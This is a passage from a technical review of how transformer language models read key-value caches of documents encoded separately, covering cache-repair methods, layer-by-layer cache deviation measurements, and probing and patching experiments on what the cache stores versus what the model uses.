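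The largest networks raised F1 by 2.1 to 26.1 points over a concatenated cache with corrected positions. The next table compares the share of the loss they removed on two sets of multi-hop questions with the share *KV Packet* removed in the same study.

| Model | Questions | KV Packet | CacheRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | MuSiQue | 26% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA | 14% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MuSiQue | 22% | 77% |
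| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 29% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MuSiQue | 36% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HotpotQA | 32% | 76% |

*CacheRepair* makes up for most of the loss and does much better than wrappers that pass nothing between documents. This advantage is not good evidence for advance computation, because *CacheRepair* and *KV Packet* differ in more than whether information can pass. *CacheRepair* also has millions of parameters, compared with sixteen vectors in *KV Packet*, and can correct every token, including errors unrelated to the content of other documents.

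Wang and colleagues trained a version in which tokens could attend only within their own document. Its F1 on MuSiQue with Qwen2.5-3B was .013, compared with .246 for the normal version after the same amount of training. The cache had scored .146 before any repair, so the restricted network made it worse, and the low score does not show that information from other documents is essential. The restricted network distorted even the first document, which needed no correction because nothing comes before it. The relative error of the keys there rose from .007 to .115. Wang and colleagues mention this distortion as a possible cause of the collapse but did not isolate its effect. Such errors can be very damaging. When they applied the values from a fully trained network but left the keys uncorrected, the model answered none of 256 questions correctly.

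In the later documents, by contrast, the restricted network brought the cache closer to joint encoding. It achieved 59% to 75% of the normal network's error reduction, depending on whether the comparison uses keys or values and the start or the interior of a document. So a good part of the difference between the two caches can be predicted from a document's own text, whatever the other documents contain. This part cannot come from combining specific facts, such as two players' goal totals. It may be a general shift that occurs whenever other text comes first.

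### Models fine-tuned to read documents separately

One can also leave the cache as it is and train the language model to read it. *TurboRAG* and Block-Attention, a method by Ma, Wang and Lan, fine-tune a model on prompts in which the documents cannot attend to one another, so that a concatenated cache is no longer unfamiliar. *KVLink* trains the model in much the same way but also inserts trained link tokens between documents. These tokens attend to the earlier documents when the system assembles the prompt, so they supply some of the missing information.

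Tachibana and colleagues describe Block-Attention and *TurboRAG* as allowing caches to be reused without significant degradation, and Yang and colleagues write that Block-Attention recovers performance on retrieval tasks. If this held generally, it would show that a model can do without computing across documents in advance, but the tests from 2026 are less favourable.

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned their five models with the published Block-Attention recipe and measured a mean multi-hop PGR of .30, well below *APE* and *KV Packet*. Fine-tuning also made the models worse at answering after joint encoding. In that setting, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 on multi-hop questions fell by .39. By these figures, the fine-tuned Llama answered better from separate caches than after joint encoding, so joint encoding may have become the unfamiliar input.

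Chen and colleagues compared *KVLink* and *KV Packet* on four test sets of 100 questions each. *KVLink* did well on simple lookups but not on multi-hop questions. Its fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model kept 90% of its joint score on biographies, 44% on HotpotQA and 26% on MuSiQue. With *KV Packet*, a Llama model of the same size without fine-tuning kept a larger share of its own joint score on all four sets.

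Scores from separate caches fall sharply as the prompt gets longer. Tachibana and colleagues used thirteen long-text tasks to compare a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned with Block-Attention against one fine-tuned on the same data in the ordinary way. At 4,000 tokens, the ordinary model scored 94.8 after joint encoding and 71.6 from separate caches, and the Block-Attention model scored 82.7 from separate caches. At 124,000 tokens, the same three scores were 80.2, 1.9 and 6.2. A prompt of that length contained more than 200 separate pieces, while the retrieval examples used for fine-tuning had ten documents each. Fine-tuning evidently made the model familiar with small sets of separate documents but not large ones. Also recomputing 15% of the tokens raised the Block-Attention model's score on the longest prompts to 56.7.

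Peng and colleagues give the most detailed account of what this kind of fine-tuning changes. They tested two models from the Block-Attention paper, both trained on the same retrieval data, one with ordinary attention and one with Block-Attention. They selected the NQ-Open questions and varied the surrounding text as in their main experiment.

| Part of the loss | Ordinary attention | Block-Attention |
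|---|---|---|
| Surrounded by prose from *Walden* | .61 | .23 |
| Added by unrelated passages | −.01 | −.03 |
| Added by similar passages | .22 | .40 |
| Total | .82 | .60 |

Fine-tuning removed more than half of the loss that occurs even when the surrounding text is irrelevant prose. Neither view of binding could easily explain this loss, but an unfamiliar cache accounts for it well. The further loss from similar passages did not shrink. It looks larger after fine-tuning because the fine-tuned model answers more questions when the passages are unrelated. When similar passages replaced unrelated ones, the ordinary model lost 55% of the questions it could still answer, and the fine-tuned Block-Attention model lost 49%.

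So even a model trained to read documents separately loses about half of the answers when similar passages are present. Missing information may be one cause, but duplicated ordering marks and plausible wrong answers could still explain this part of the loss. The two models answered different sets of questions (83 and 111), so small differences between them mean little.

Even if fine-tuning succeeded completely, we would learn little about the original model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and it rewards the model for doing all cross-document work at the question tokens. A model that used to prepare comparisons while reading the second document could learn to make them later. Success would show that a transformer of that size has enough layers to do this work once it reaches the question, which supports late binding as a possible design, but it would not show that the model worked this way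 before fine-tuning.

*KV Packet* raises a milder version of the same problem. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, but training on the model's own answers can make the added vectors change how the model reads. *APE* and Link0 involve no such training, so their results are better evidence about the original model, even though these methods remove less of the loss.

### How much each explanation can claim

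The unfamiliar input accounts for at least the part of the loss that the model recovers without any exchange between documents, so missing information could account for at most the rest.

| Test on multi-hop questions | Repair | Unfamiliar input, at least | Missing information, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, mean of five models | LegoLink, k = 0 | 20% | 80% |
| Shi and colleagues, mean of five models | APE | 36% | 64% |
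| Shi and colleagues, mean of five models | KV Packet | 39% | 61% |
| Wang and colleagues, three models, two datasets | KV Packet | 14% to 36% | 64% to 86% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | KV Packet | 85% | 15% |

The tests by Shi and colleagues cover the most models and are the best basis for a general estimate. They suggest that an unfamiliar cache causes at least about two-fifths of the loss on multi-hop questions, and that missing information causes at most about three-fifths.

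Missing information probably accounts for less of the loss than this maximum, because no repair makes the cache fully familiar. For example, Chen and colleagues asked the model to find items hidden in texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, which requires nothing from the other documents. *KV Packet* removed only 60% to 74% of the loss. The rest is very likely due to unfamiliarity that the wrappers failed to repair, and a similar remainder probably exists on multi-hop questions.

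On the other hand, a repair can also help the model in ways unrelated to the damage from joining. Trained wrappers may adapt the model to the task, and the sharper attention in *APE* might also help with a jointly encoded cache. In that case, even the minimum estimate of the loss from unfamiliar input would be too high.

There is hardly any direct evidence of how much of the loss, at minimum, comes from missing information. The closest is the 8% gain Chen and colleagues got by restoring attention between documents, and part of that may also come from the cache being more familiar to the model. A successful repair, like a correct answer from separate caches, does not show that the model works the same way when the documents are encoded together.

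## What the difference between caches at each layer shows

Researchers can also study joined caches without looking at the answers. They encode the same documents jointly and separately, correct the positions, and subtract one set of keys and values from the other. Yao and colleagues call the result KV deviation. For token $j$ at layer $i$, it is

$$\Delta_i[j] = \big|\,KV_i[j] - KV_i^{\text{joint}}[j]\,\big|$$

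If a model combines documents in advance, the results must be somewhere in this difference between the caches, because they depend on text that is unavailable when each document is encoded separately. But the caches can differ a great deal even if the joined one contains everything the answer requires.

### Where the difference begins

The two caches match in the first layer, but that layer's attention output differs because a token in a later document attends to fewer tokens when the model encodes that document alone. The second layer computes its keys and values from this output, so the caches begin to differ there.

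Papers number layers differently. Pandey, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKVShift*, compare values at what they call the first layer, numbered 1. These values would be identical at the true first layer, so they very likely count from zero. Yao and colleagues also describe comparing tokens at the first layer, while Peng and colleagues use the second layer in their version of the same method.

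Peng and colleagues proved an exact formula for the difference in the first layer's attention output. Take one head and one token in a later document. Under joint encoding, a share $\alpha$ of the token's attention goes to earlier documents. Let $o_{\text{cross}}$ be the output the head would give if it attended only to those documents, and $o_{\text{own}}$ the output if it attended only to the prompt's instruction and the token's own document. Then

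$$o_{\text{joint}} - o_{\text{separate}} = \alpha\,(o_{\text{cross}} - o_{\text{own}}) + (o_{\text{own}} - o_{\text{separate}})$$

The first term is the effect of the missing attention, and the second is an effect of position. In their set-up, the model encodes each document directly after the instruction, so the instruction is closer to the document than it will be in the final prompt, and the document's tokens give it different attention weights. Rotating the keys afterwards cannot undo this, because the model has already used those weights.

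The formula follows from how the softmax divides attention. If the exponentials for the instruction and the token's own document sum to 20, and those for earlier documents sum to 5, then $\alpha$ is 5/25, or 20%. If $o_{\text{own}}$ is (6, 2) and $o_{\text{cross}}$ is (1, 7), the joint output is 0.8 × (6, 2) + 0.2 × (1, 7) = (5, 3). Without the earlier documents, the head outputs (6, 2), so attending to them changes the output by (−1, 1).

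Suppose the closer instruction changes the separate output from (6, 2) to (5.6, 2.3). The position term is then (0.4, −0.3), and the total difference shrinks to (−0.6, 0.7). The size of the first term also depends on what the earlier documents contain. If $o_{\text{cross}}$ were (5.5, 2.5), close to what the token gets from its own document, the same 20% would change the output by only (−0.1, 0.1).

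The proof requires that the token and everything it attends to have the same vectors under both procedures. For later documents, this is guaranteed only at the first layer. At higher layers, the vectors of the document's own tokens have changed too, so the second term also contains differences from the layers below. The first document has nothing before it, so its cache is the same under both procedures at every layer.

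Peng and colleagues checked the formula on 30 questions for each of nine combinations of model and dataset, and its two sides differed by at most 0.0000006. The table shows their measurements for general-knowledge questions from NQ-Open, with up to 30 passages in a prompt.

| Model | α, second passage | α, last passage | Size of position term relative to missing attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | .19 | .36 | .45 |
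| Llama-3.1-8B | .24 | .60 | .63 |
| Mistral-7B | .21 | .62 | .38 |

In two of the three models, tokens in the last passage give about three-fifths of their first-layer attention to earlier passages. Losing that attention is less serious than it sounds, because no token has taken in any context yet at this layer. A token can therefore pick up only a blend of individual words' values. It might get some information about "Messi" and "13", but not about how they are connected.

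The share of missing attention also predicts the damage poorly. Qwen3-8B gives far less first-layer attention to earlier passages than the other two models, but all three lost a similar share of the selected NQ-Open questions.

### Which tokens differ most

The formula suggests that tokens at the start of a document deviate most, since they have few tokens of their own document to attend to. Suppose, ignoring the instruction, that each token of the document adds 1 to the softmax sum and the earlier documents together add 20. Then $\alpha$ is 20/25, or 80%, for the fifth token, 20% for the 80th and 5% for the 380th.

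Wang and colleagues found such a peak when they compared the caches of three models on the same 256 multi-hop prompts from MuSiQue. They measured relative error, the square root of the summed squared differences divided by the summed squares of the joint entries. In the table, "start" means the first eight tokens of every document after the first, and "interior" means the rest of those documents.

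| Model | Keys, start | Keys, interior | Values, start | Values, interior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | .31 | .18 | .60 | .34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .57 | .32 | .73 | .44 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | .55 | .31 | .71 | .39 |

The error at the start is 1.7 to 1.8 times the error in the interior. For the first document, where the two caches should be identical, the error is about 0.01 for keys and 0.03 for values. This is probably rounding, and it indicates that little of the error in the other documents is measurement noise.

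The interior errors are well above this level, so the deviation runs through whole documents. This can be true even though Yao and colleagues found that about 10% to 15% of tokens deviated much more than the others. They plotted the deviation of each token on one layer for three models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, also on MuSiQue, and explain the result by the sparseness of attention: only a few tokens attend strongly to another document. A small group of tokens may deviate strongly while nearly all the others deviate moderately, and an average over the interior would not reveal such a group. Some tokens in this group may also be mere sinks or separators, like those with large key deviations in the prompt that Tachibana and colleagues examined.

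*DARIC* measured the distance between separately and jointly computed keys and values, after scaling them all to length one so that only their directions counted. With Mistral-7B and Qwen3-32B, this distance fell from the start of a document to its end, as in the measurements by Wang and colleagues. It was also larger for documents later in the prompt. This matches the rise of $\alpha$ from the second passage to the last, since later documents have more text before them that separate encoding hides.

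The average deviation also rose steadily with the number of separately encoded parts. The researchers kept the text the same and merged neighbouring parts, so that the model encoded it in 1 to 20 parts. Merging parts also reduces the number of surplus sinks, so the test does not isolate the effect of the missing attention.

The trends also held in further tests on question answering, program code, retrieval and summarization, where between 87% and 100% of individual prompts followed them. But *DARIC* gives no results by layer.

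### Uneven growth with depth

One might expect the deviation to grow from layer to layer. Each layer adds an update to a token's vector, so the difference between the two runs changes as follows, where $\delta_\ell$ is the difference before layer $\ell$ and $u_\ell$ is the update:

$$\delta_{\ell+1} = \delta_\ell + \big(u_\ell^{\text{joint}} - u_\ell^{\text{separate}}\big)$$

Each layer starts with the difference from earlier layers and usually adds to it, because that layer also lacks attention to other documents. The document's tokens also attend to one another, so a difference in one token spreads to later ones.

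But under this formula the difference does not have to grow, because an update can cancel part of the earlier difference. The relative error can also fall while the difference stays the same. For example, if a number in the vector is 12 under joint encoding and 10 under separate encoding, the error is 17%. If the next layer adds 12 to both, they become 24 and 22, and the error falls to 8%.

Yao and colleagues compared neighbouring layers and found that the tokens with the highest deviation on one layer usually have the highest deviation on the next. They think this is because a token's vector changes slowly between layers. They measured rank correlation, which compares the order of the tokens but ignores the size of the deviations. If three tokens have deviations of 1, 2 and 8 on one layer and 0.5, 1 and 4 on the next, the rank correlation is perfect even though each deviation has halved.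 The result therefore can't show that deviation grows, but it does help predict which tokens will deviate, and CacheBlend uses it for that. Yao and colleagues thought a single early layer wouldn't predict this reliably enough for the deep layers, so CacheBlend starts with slightly more tokens than it needs and drops some at each of the following layers.

The error maps by Wang and colleagues show the depth pattern more directly. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the relative error is larger in several of the middle and upper layers. The error in these layers is high along the whole length of a document, so they appear as bands across the map. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B also have such bands. If the error built up steadily with depth, the map would darken gradually from bottom to top.

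*RelayCaching* (2026) gives another per-layer curve. It describes a system for groups of models that pass text to one another, which reuses the cache a model writes while generating text. The cosine similarity between the values in this cache and those from a full prefill was high in the early layers, lowest in the middle, and partly recovered in the deep layers. The researchers also replaced the reused entries with prefilled ones over different ranges of layers and checked how close the values of the following tokens came to those from a full prefill. They concluded that the middle layers contribute most to later errors. These caches did not come from separately encoded documents, so the curve may look different for joined caches.

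So the deviation grows unevenly with depth. It starts at zero, becomes large in certain layers, and in *RelayCaching* shrinks again towards the end, possibly because the last layers mainly prepare the next word. Nearby text usually determines that word, and that text is the same in both runs.

Comparisons between layers also depend on how the error is measured. If all keys at some layer share a large constant part, their relative error will be small even when the part that differs between tokens is badly wrong.

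Differences in the documents' caches also affect how the model processes the question. Wang and colleagues measured the attention output at the last token of the question in Qwen2.5-3B and found a relative error of .60 across all layers, about twice the error of the values in the interior of the documents and over three times that of the keys. The last token attends to deviating keys and values at every layer, which also changes its own query, so moderate errors in the cache can add up to a large one where the model forms its answer.

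### How much of the difference could be content

Pandey and colleagues looked at the pattern of the differences within one piece of text. For each token they subtracted the reused key or value from the freshly computed one. They then split this difference into an offset $\mu$, which is the same for all tokens of the piece, and a remainder $\xi_j$ for each token:

$$r_j = \mu + \xi_j$$

Suppose four tokens differ by 2, 3, 6 and 9 in some coordinate. The offset is their mean, 5. The squares of the differences sum to 130, and the offset accounts for 4 × 5² = 100 of that, or 77%. In the real caches, the offset accounted for 64% to 86% of the sum of squares, depending on the layer and on whether the vectors were keys or values. An offset estimated from a random tenth of the tokens did almost as well as the true mean.

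A shared offset has a limited effect on what a later query can read. If $\mu_K$ is the offset of the stored, rotated keys and $\mu_V$ that of the values, then

$$q \cdot (k_j + \mu_K) = q \cdot k_j + q \cdot \mu_K, \qquad \sum_j a_j (v_j + \mu_V) = \sum_j a_j v_j + A\,\mu_V$$

where the sums run over the tokens of one document and $A$ is the total attention that the document receives. The key offset raises or lowers the scores of all the document's tokens equally. It changes how much attention the document gets compared with others, but not which of its tokens stand out. The value offset adds the same vector in the same proportion, whichever of the document's tokens the query picks.

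A joined cache that lacks the offset could therefore direct attention to the wrong document even if it kept every fact from the right one. This might partly explain why the question's tokens usually attended mostly to the last document in the tests by Peng and colleagues.

The offset might still carry some information from earlier text, such as its topic or that a list is in progress. In the World Cup example, this would include the kind of fact that the second passage contains. A comparison stored at the token "8" would mostly belong to the remainder, because it concerns that token. The remainder makes up between 14% and 36% of the squared difference, but an answer can depend entirely on a small remainder.

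Two results from the same study fit this division. Qwen2.5-3B reached an F1 of .319 on questions about long conversations when a tenth of the tokens were recomputed and the rest were shifted by the offset, close to the .339 of joint encoding. But on tasks that combine several pieces of stored text, every method remained further behind joint encoding. Pandey and colleagues think such tasks depend more on how the agent reasons than on the cache. Missing combinations in the remainder could also explain the wider gap.

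The size of the offset may differ in ordinary documents. Pandey and colleagues studied AI agents' memory, which stores past conversations as notes with summaries, keywords and tags. These notes share a format, so they could shift more uniformly than prose does. The split into an offset and small remainders also fits keys better than values, especially in the early layers.

Wang and colleagues pooled the differences for 8,192 tokens from 128 prompts. To describe 95% of the squared difference, they needed 1,990 independent directions for Qwen2.5-3B and 3,298 for Qwen2.5-14B. This rules out a single shift that every joined cache lacks and that an engineer could add back. Each document could still have its own offset, however. The prompts contained up to 20 documents each, so these offsets alone could take up more than two thousand directions.

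The offsets would then depend on the document, on what comes before it, or on both. The document must account for a good part, because Wang and colleagues' network could predict much of the difference even though it was restricted to one document at a time.

The size of a deviation also doesn't indicate how much it matters. Wang and colleagues found that values had a larger relative error than keys in all three models they measured. Yet applying only the value corrections from their trained network made the answers much worse, while applying only the key corrections raised Qwen2.5-3B's F1 from 13.5 to 18.8 on a scale of 100. Applying both raised it to 26.6. The network had learned to correct keys and values together, so testing either correction alone puts it at a disadvantage, but the result shows that bringing the more deviant part closer to joint encoding can make the answers worse. In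 tests by Peng and colleagues, recomputed entries that still differed from the joint ones by 23% to 30% gave better answers than the joint entries did.

### Filler in the upper layers

If the upper layers of the cache hold content that the model needs, replacing that content should ruin the answers. Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, using models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. After the model had read a whole prompt normally, the researchers overwrote the prompt's keys and values from a chosen layer upward, left the lower layers unchanged, and let the model write its answer.

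They used several replacements, including one made of zeros. Another came from a prompt of the same length that kept the chat template, the fixed markers around a user's message, but repeated the letter "a" in place of the message.

Qwen3-4B normally solved 90% of 100 arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K collection. With filler from layer 30 upward, counting from zero, it still solved 88%. With zeros from the same layer it solved 48%, and with zeros from layer 27 only 1%. Both replacements were harmless when they started at layer 33 or later. In another test, the model wrote part of its answer before the replacement. Writing 25 tokens first was enough to bring the score to 87% with filler from layer 27, while with zeros it took about 170. Results were broadly similar for the other three models and for two sets of programming problems.

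The filler contains none of the problem either, so lost content explains little of the harm from zeros. A key of zeros gets a score of zero, and the exponential of zero is 1, so each of these tokens still receives a share of the attention but returns a value of zeros. Zeros also destroy the attention sink at the start of the prompt, which the filler probably preserves. The study did not test which features of the filler are essential. But the contrast shows that measuring deviation can be misleading, because a cache with entirely the wrong content can still work if its form is like that of the caches the model normally uses.

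The test does not show that a model could read a question against filler, because the model had already read the question with the cache intact. The question's tokens could have collected the relevant information before the researchers changed anything. In the layers below the cut, both the problem and whatever those tokens had collected remained available while the model wrote its answer.

This limit matters less for the upper layers. What the question's tokens read at layer 30 or above can reach later words only through cache entries at still higher layers, which the researchers had overwritten, or through the first word of the answer, which the model generated before the change. Apart from that word, Qwen3-4B solved the problems without anything that the prompt's tokens had read in the top layers.

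If the same is true of prompts with several documents, deviation in the top layers of a joined cache should do little harm, and the errors that matter should be in the lower and middle layers. The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced also suggest this. In their 80-layer model, the word for the answer had reached the last token by layer 56, which is proportionally lower than layer 30 of Qwen3-4B's 36. However, the arithmetic problems are short and come as a single text. A joined cache also deviates at nearly every layer, while the filler left the lower layers exact.

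Content mattered in the lower layers. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues replaced the cache for one programming problem with the cache for another. The lower the cut, the more of the answer the model generally had to write before the swap to recover. It had to write more when the other problem was of a different type, such as sorting instead of searching. It had to write the least when the replacement was plain filler, so content from the wrong problem did more harm than no content.

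## What the cache stores and what the model uses

A model can store information in its cache and then hardly ever use it. If this is common, late binding and advance computation could both be partly right. The cache for a later document would contain results that depend on an earlier one, but the model would still look up the original facts and combine them again when it processes the question. Caches computed separately would then differ a good deal from those computed together, but using the separate ones would do little harm.

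### Present, recoverable and used

To find out, we have to ask three things about any piece of information:

- Is it present, so that the stored vectors would differ if the fact were different?
- Can some reader recover it from those vectors?
- Does the unmodified model use it when it answers?

The presence of information in the cache is weak evidence that the model uses it. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that in a deterministic model, the input already fixes everything the model computes later. Under joint encoding, document B's cache entries depend on document A, so they will usually contain some trace of it, but that trace may be too scrambled for the model to use.

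Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, put the gap between having and using information into a formula. With $V$ for the correct answer, $H$ for the model's vector at the last token and $Y$ for the answer it gives,

$$I_{\text{available}} = I(V;H), \qquad I_{\text{used}} = I(V;Y), \qquad \eta = \frac{I_{\text{used}}}{I_{\text{available}}}$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose four answers are equally likely. A vector that always identifies the correct one carries two bits. If the model's answer only ever narrows the choice to two, it uses one bit, and $\eta$ is 0.5.

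In one test, a text assigns "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with 256 tokens of filler after each, and the model must then give the first key's word. When Qwen2.5-3B gave a wrong word, a linear probe could still recover the right one from the model's last vector in 74% of cases, compared with 2% by chance. In those cases, the information had reached the token that produces the answer.

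Researchers have three main methods, and each answers a different question.

| Method | What researchers do | What success shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | train a classifier on stored vectors | the classifier can recover the information | whether the model uses it |
| Patching | replace stored vectors with vectors from another text | the answer depends on those vectors | what they contain |
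| Trained reader | keep the cache fixed and train the model to answer from it | a model of the same design can recover the information | whether the untrained model does so |

A probe can also succeed by memorizing its training examples. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a check proposed by Hewitt and Liang, in which the probe has to learn random labels. If it learns those just as well, its success is weak evidence about the vectors. Researchers often prefer simple probes to limit memorization, but that preference is disputed because a simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated form.

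Patching between well-chosen pairs of texts can also narrow down what a vector contains. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* uses a text in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the boxes then swap contents. The researchers copied the attention pattern of one group of heads in Gemma-9B from a second text into this one. When the second text had different objects, such as an egg, the score for "egg" rose by only 0.26. When it pointed to a different place in the list, the score for the object at that place in the original text rose by 6.79. These heads therefore select where to read, and the object comes from the sentence that first mentioned it.

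### A frozen writer and a trained reader

Wu and Shomali designed an experiment to separate what a cache holds from what the model reads. Each text describes some boxes ("Box F has the needle") and then gives one operation ("Swap the contents of Box F and Box B"). If Box B held a comb, Box F now contains the comb. The operation line names no object, but the model computed the line's keys and values after reading the descriptions, so they might contain information about the needle and the comb.

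1. The unmodified model, called the writer, reads the text and fills the cache.
2. The researchers hide all descriptions from the tokens of the question and answer, which can still attend to the operation line.
3. The same model answers the question with a small adapter switched on. In this role it is called the reader.
4. Training adjusts only the adapter. At every step, the writer fills the cache again without it.

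The adapter adds trainable matrices to the attention layers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, these matrices have 13.6 million parameters, about 0.2% of the model's size. The adapter acts only on the question and answer tokens, so it can't change the cache it reads. Any information about the hidden objects must therefore come from entries that the unmodified model wrote.

The table gives the share of correct answers with the descriptions hidden. The ranges cover questions about both boxes and, for the trained readers, three training runs.

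| Model | Untrained | Trained with descriptions visible | Trained with descriptions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00 | 0.00–0.09 | 0.75–0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03–0.25 | 0.88–0.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00–0.06 | 0.00–0.25 | 0.78–1.00 |

The untrained models could name a box from the operation line every time, but they could not get the object from it. Practice with the task did not help much by itself. The readers in the middle column saw the same texts in the same order, but a reader learned to use the stored objects only when it could not look them up in the descriptions.

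The researchers repeated the test with short programs that assign numbers to four variables and then swap two of them. On 300 new programs, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model answered 15% correctly from the operation line, and the trained readers 61% to 69%. Several controls help to show where these answers came from:

- When the researchers replaced the operation line's entries with those from a program with entirely different numbers, the trained readers fell to between 1% and 4%.
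- When the readers could see only a later comment line, which had attended to even more of the program, they answered about 6% correctly.
- For an operation such as a = b, training made the values of a and b recoverable from the line, but hardly those of variables that it does not mention.

The result for the comment line is less decisive than it looks, because those readers were trained on operation lines, and a reader trained on the comments might have found more. The comparison between variables is stronger evidence, since the same adapter had the same opportunity to learn all four. This comparison suggests that a token stores details of earlier text mainly about the things its own line refers to.

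### An address and a payload

The next experiments show how the untrained model uses the operation line. In one program, a = 14, b = 18, c = 20 and d = 11, and the operation a = b + 1 then changes a to 19. Wu and Shomali ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a second program with the same four numbers but the operation a = c + 1. They then copied the keys and values of that operation line into the first program's cache and asked the model for the value of a.

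The untrained model now answered 21 in 64% of cases, compared with 1% without the transplant. This is not surprising, because swapping a line's entire cache has much the same effect as rewriting the line. But when the researchers also hid the line c = 20 from the question, the model never answered 21. The transplanted line made the model look up c, and the model still needed the original assignment to get the number.

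In another test, the second program kept the operation a = b + 1 but set b to 22. The researchers transplanted that program's operation line and hid all four assignments, so a reader could answer 23 only by getting 22 from the operation line. The trained readers answered 23 in 47% to 51% of cases, and the untrained model in 12%. Without a transplant, or with one from an unrelated program, the rate was at most 5%.

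Wu and Shomali call these two functions routing and payload access, using the vocabulary that Prakash and colleagues introduced for lookbacks. In the table, routing is the increase in answers that follow the transplanted address, and payload is the share of answers that use the transplanted number when all assignments are hidden.

| Model | Routing, untrained | Routing, trained | Payload, untrained | Payload, trained |
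|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.12 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.46–0.77 | 0.19 | 0.30–0.33 |

An operation leaves both an address and a payload in the cache, but the model mostly uses only the address. This view fits much of the evidence on both sides. The model carries information from one line to another before any question arrives, but it still looks back at the original line for its answer, even when that line is hidden. Hiding only the assignment of b reduced the untrained Llama model's accuracy from 93% to zero, although a trained reader can often recover the number from the operation line.

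Even the trained readers tended to use visible text. When the transplanted line carried b = 22 and the visible program also contained c = 22, the readers often answered 23. They did so much less often once the researchers hid the line for c, so they had apparently used the stored number to find a matching line.

### One token, four layers

The number is stored in a very small part of the cache. Transplanting the keys and values of a single token, the "b" in a = b + 1, worked as well as transplanting those of the whole line, while transplanting those of all the other tokens in the line had no effect. In the 32-layer Llama model, the readers took the number mainly from layers 12 to 15 and less from layers 8 to 11. In Mistral-7B, they used layers 14 to 17.

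The untrained model keeps its address at the same token and in the same layers. When the researchers overwrote the entries there with entries for a variable that has no value, its accuracy fell from 99% to about 24%. In about half of the programs, it added one to the old value of a instead. It evidently does not search for b again when the address is missing.

The address contains more than the variable's name. In programs where the name, the line number and the value each pointed to a different variable, moving only the name redirected the answer in 41% of cases. Moving the line number did so in 32%, and moving the value in 13%. The line number and the value both come from an earlier line, so the token claim fails here too.

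When the researchers asked for b instead of a, however, the same transplanted token gave 22 about as often as it had given 23 before. So the token stores the number that the operation reads rather than the finished result, and the trained reader adds one after it reads the question. None of the tokens after "b" supplied the sum. The swaps might work the same way, since a reader asked about Box F needs only the contents of Box B. This is clear evidence that models copy content between lines in advance, but much weaker evidence that they compute new facts from it.

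Copied content also appeared in short stories. For example, a sentence might say that Jack moved an apple to the green box without repeating where the apple had been. When the rest of the story was hidden, the untrained model named the first location in 4% of cases, while the trained readers named it in 97% to 100%.

### How a linear probe can miss what a reader finds

The probes that Tang and colleagues trained on operation phrases recovered little about the updated box contents. Even in Llama-3.1-70B, the probes identified 51% of the objects in a box, and only 15% of their predictions were correct. These results seem to conflict with the trained reader's results, but the experiments differ in several ways.

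Depth is the most obvious difference. The probes covered only the last layer, while the trained readers took the payload from layers just before the middle of the network. The cache contains nothing from the last layer's output, which is used to predict the next token. The choice of token may matter less, since the box number in an operation phrase plays a similar role to "b".

The probes also had a harder task than the trained reader. They had to report everything a box contained after as many as twelve operations, while the reader needed only one object or number after one operation. A model might store what each operation refers to without keeping a running total, in which case both experiments' results would be correct.

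Finally, a linear probe can only add up the numbers in one vector with fixed weights and compare the sum with a threshold. Suppose two numbers in the vector have the same sign when an object is in the box and opposite signs when it isn't. Then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean the object is in the box, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean it isn't. No choice of weights or threshold separates these cases, but a network with several layers can. The trained reader has all of the model's layers, and the question specifies which information it needs.

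In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied records that change over time and tried to tell from the cache what role a later record plays, such as replacing the value in an earlier one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, measuring the distance between the two records' stored values scored 0.41 with Qwen3.8-27B. A trained classifier scored 0.86 when the records were encoded jointly, but only 0.51 when they were encoded separately. The distance measure therefore missed information that the classifier could recover, though the classifier could do so only when the later record had attended to the earlier one.

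### Finding an answer or computing it

A trained reader may compute the answer instead of finding it in the cache. The adapter could have learned to turn some obscure trace there into a number, using steps that the original model never performs. Wu and Shomali had no control that matched the adapter's capacity, and they concede that their experiment can't distinguish a lookup from a new computation. They also tried training only parts of the adapter, but the results don't settle the question. Training only the query and key matrices was enough, and training only the value and attention output matrices also worked, though less reliably.

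They reply that the reader's information must still come from the cache. The numbers were random, the assignments were hidden, and training never changed the writer. A reader can't compute 22 from an address that only identifies the second line. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the finding that an operation line contains information from earlier lines, but it does weaken the description of that information as a ready-made payload.

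Other results partly support the objection. Readers trained on numbers from 10 to 25 got only 3% to 17% right when the numbers ranged from 30 to 45. They failed because the answer was unfamiliar, since accuracy held up when only the other numbers in the program were unfamiliar. Training on numbers from 10 to 99 raised accuracy on the 30 to 45 range to between 36% and 47%, but accuracy stayed near zero for numbers from 200 to 299. The adapter had apparently learned to translate particular stored numbers into particular answers, which is less general than a lookup. A reader trained on three box operations also failed completely on a fourth.

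### When the untrained model does use stored results

The middle view does not hold for every task. Wu and Shomali also gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice exam questions and hid the question, but not the answer choices, from the tokens that produce the answer. Without further training, the model still answered 60% correctly, compared with 64% when nothing was hidden. When the hidden question came from another subject, it answered 30% correctly. The entries for the choices therefore contained information that depended on the question, and the unmodified model used it.

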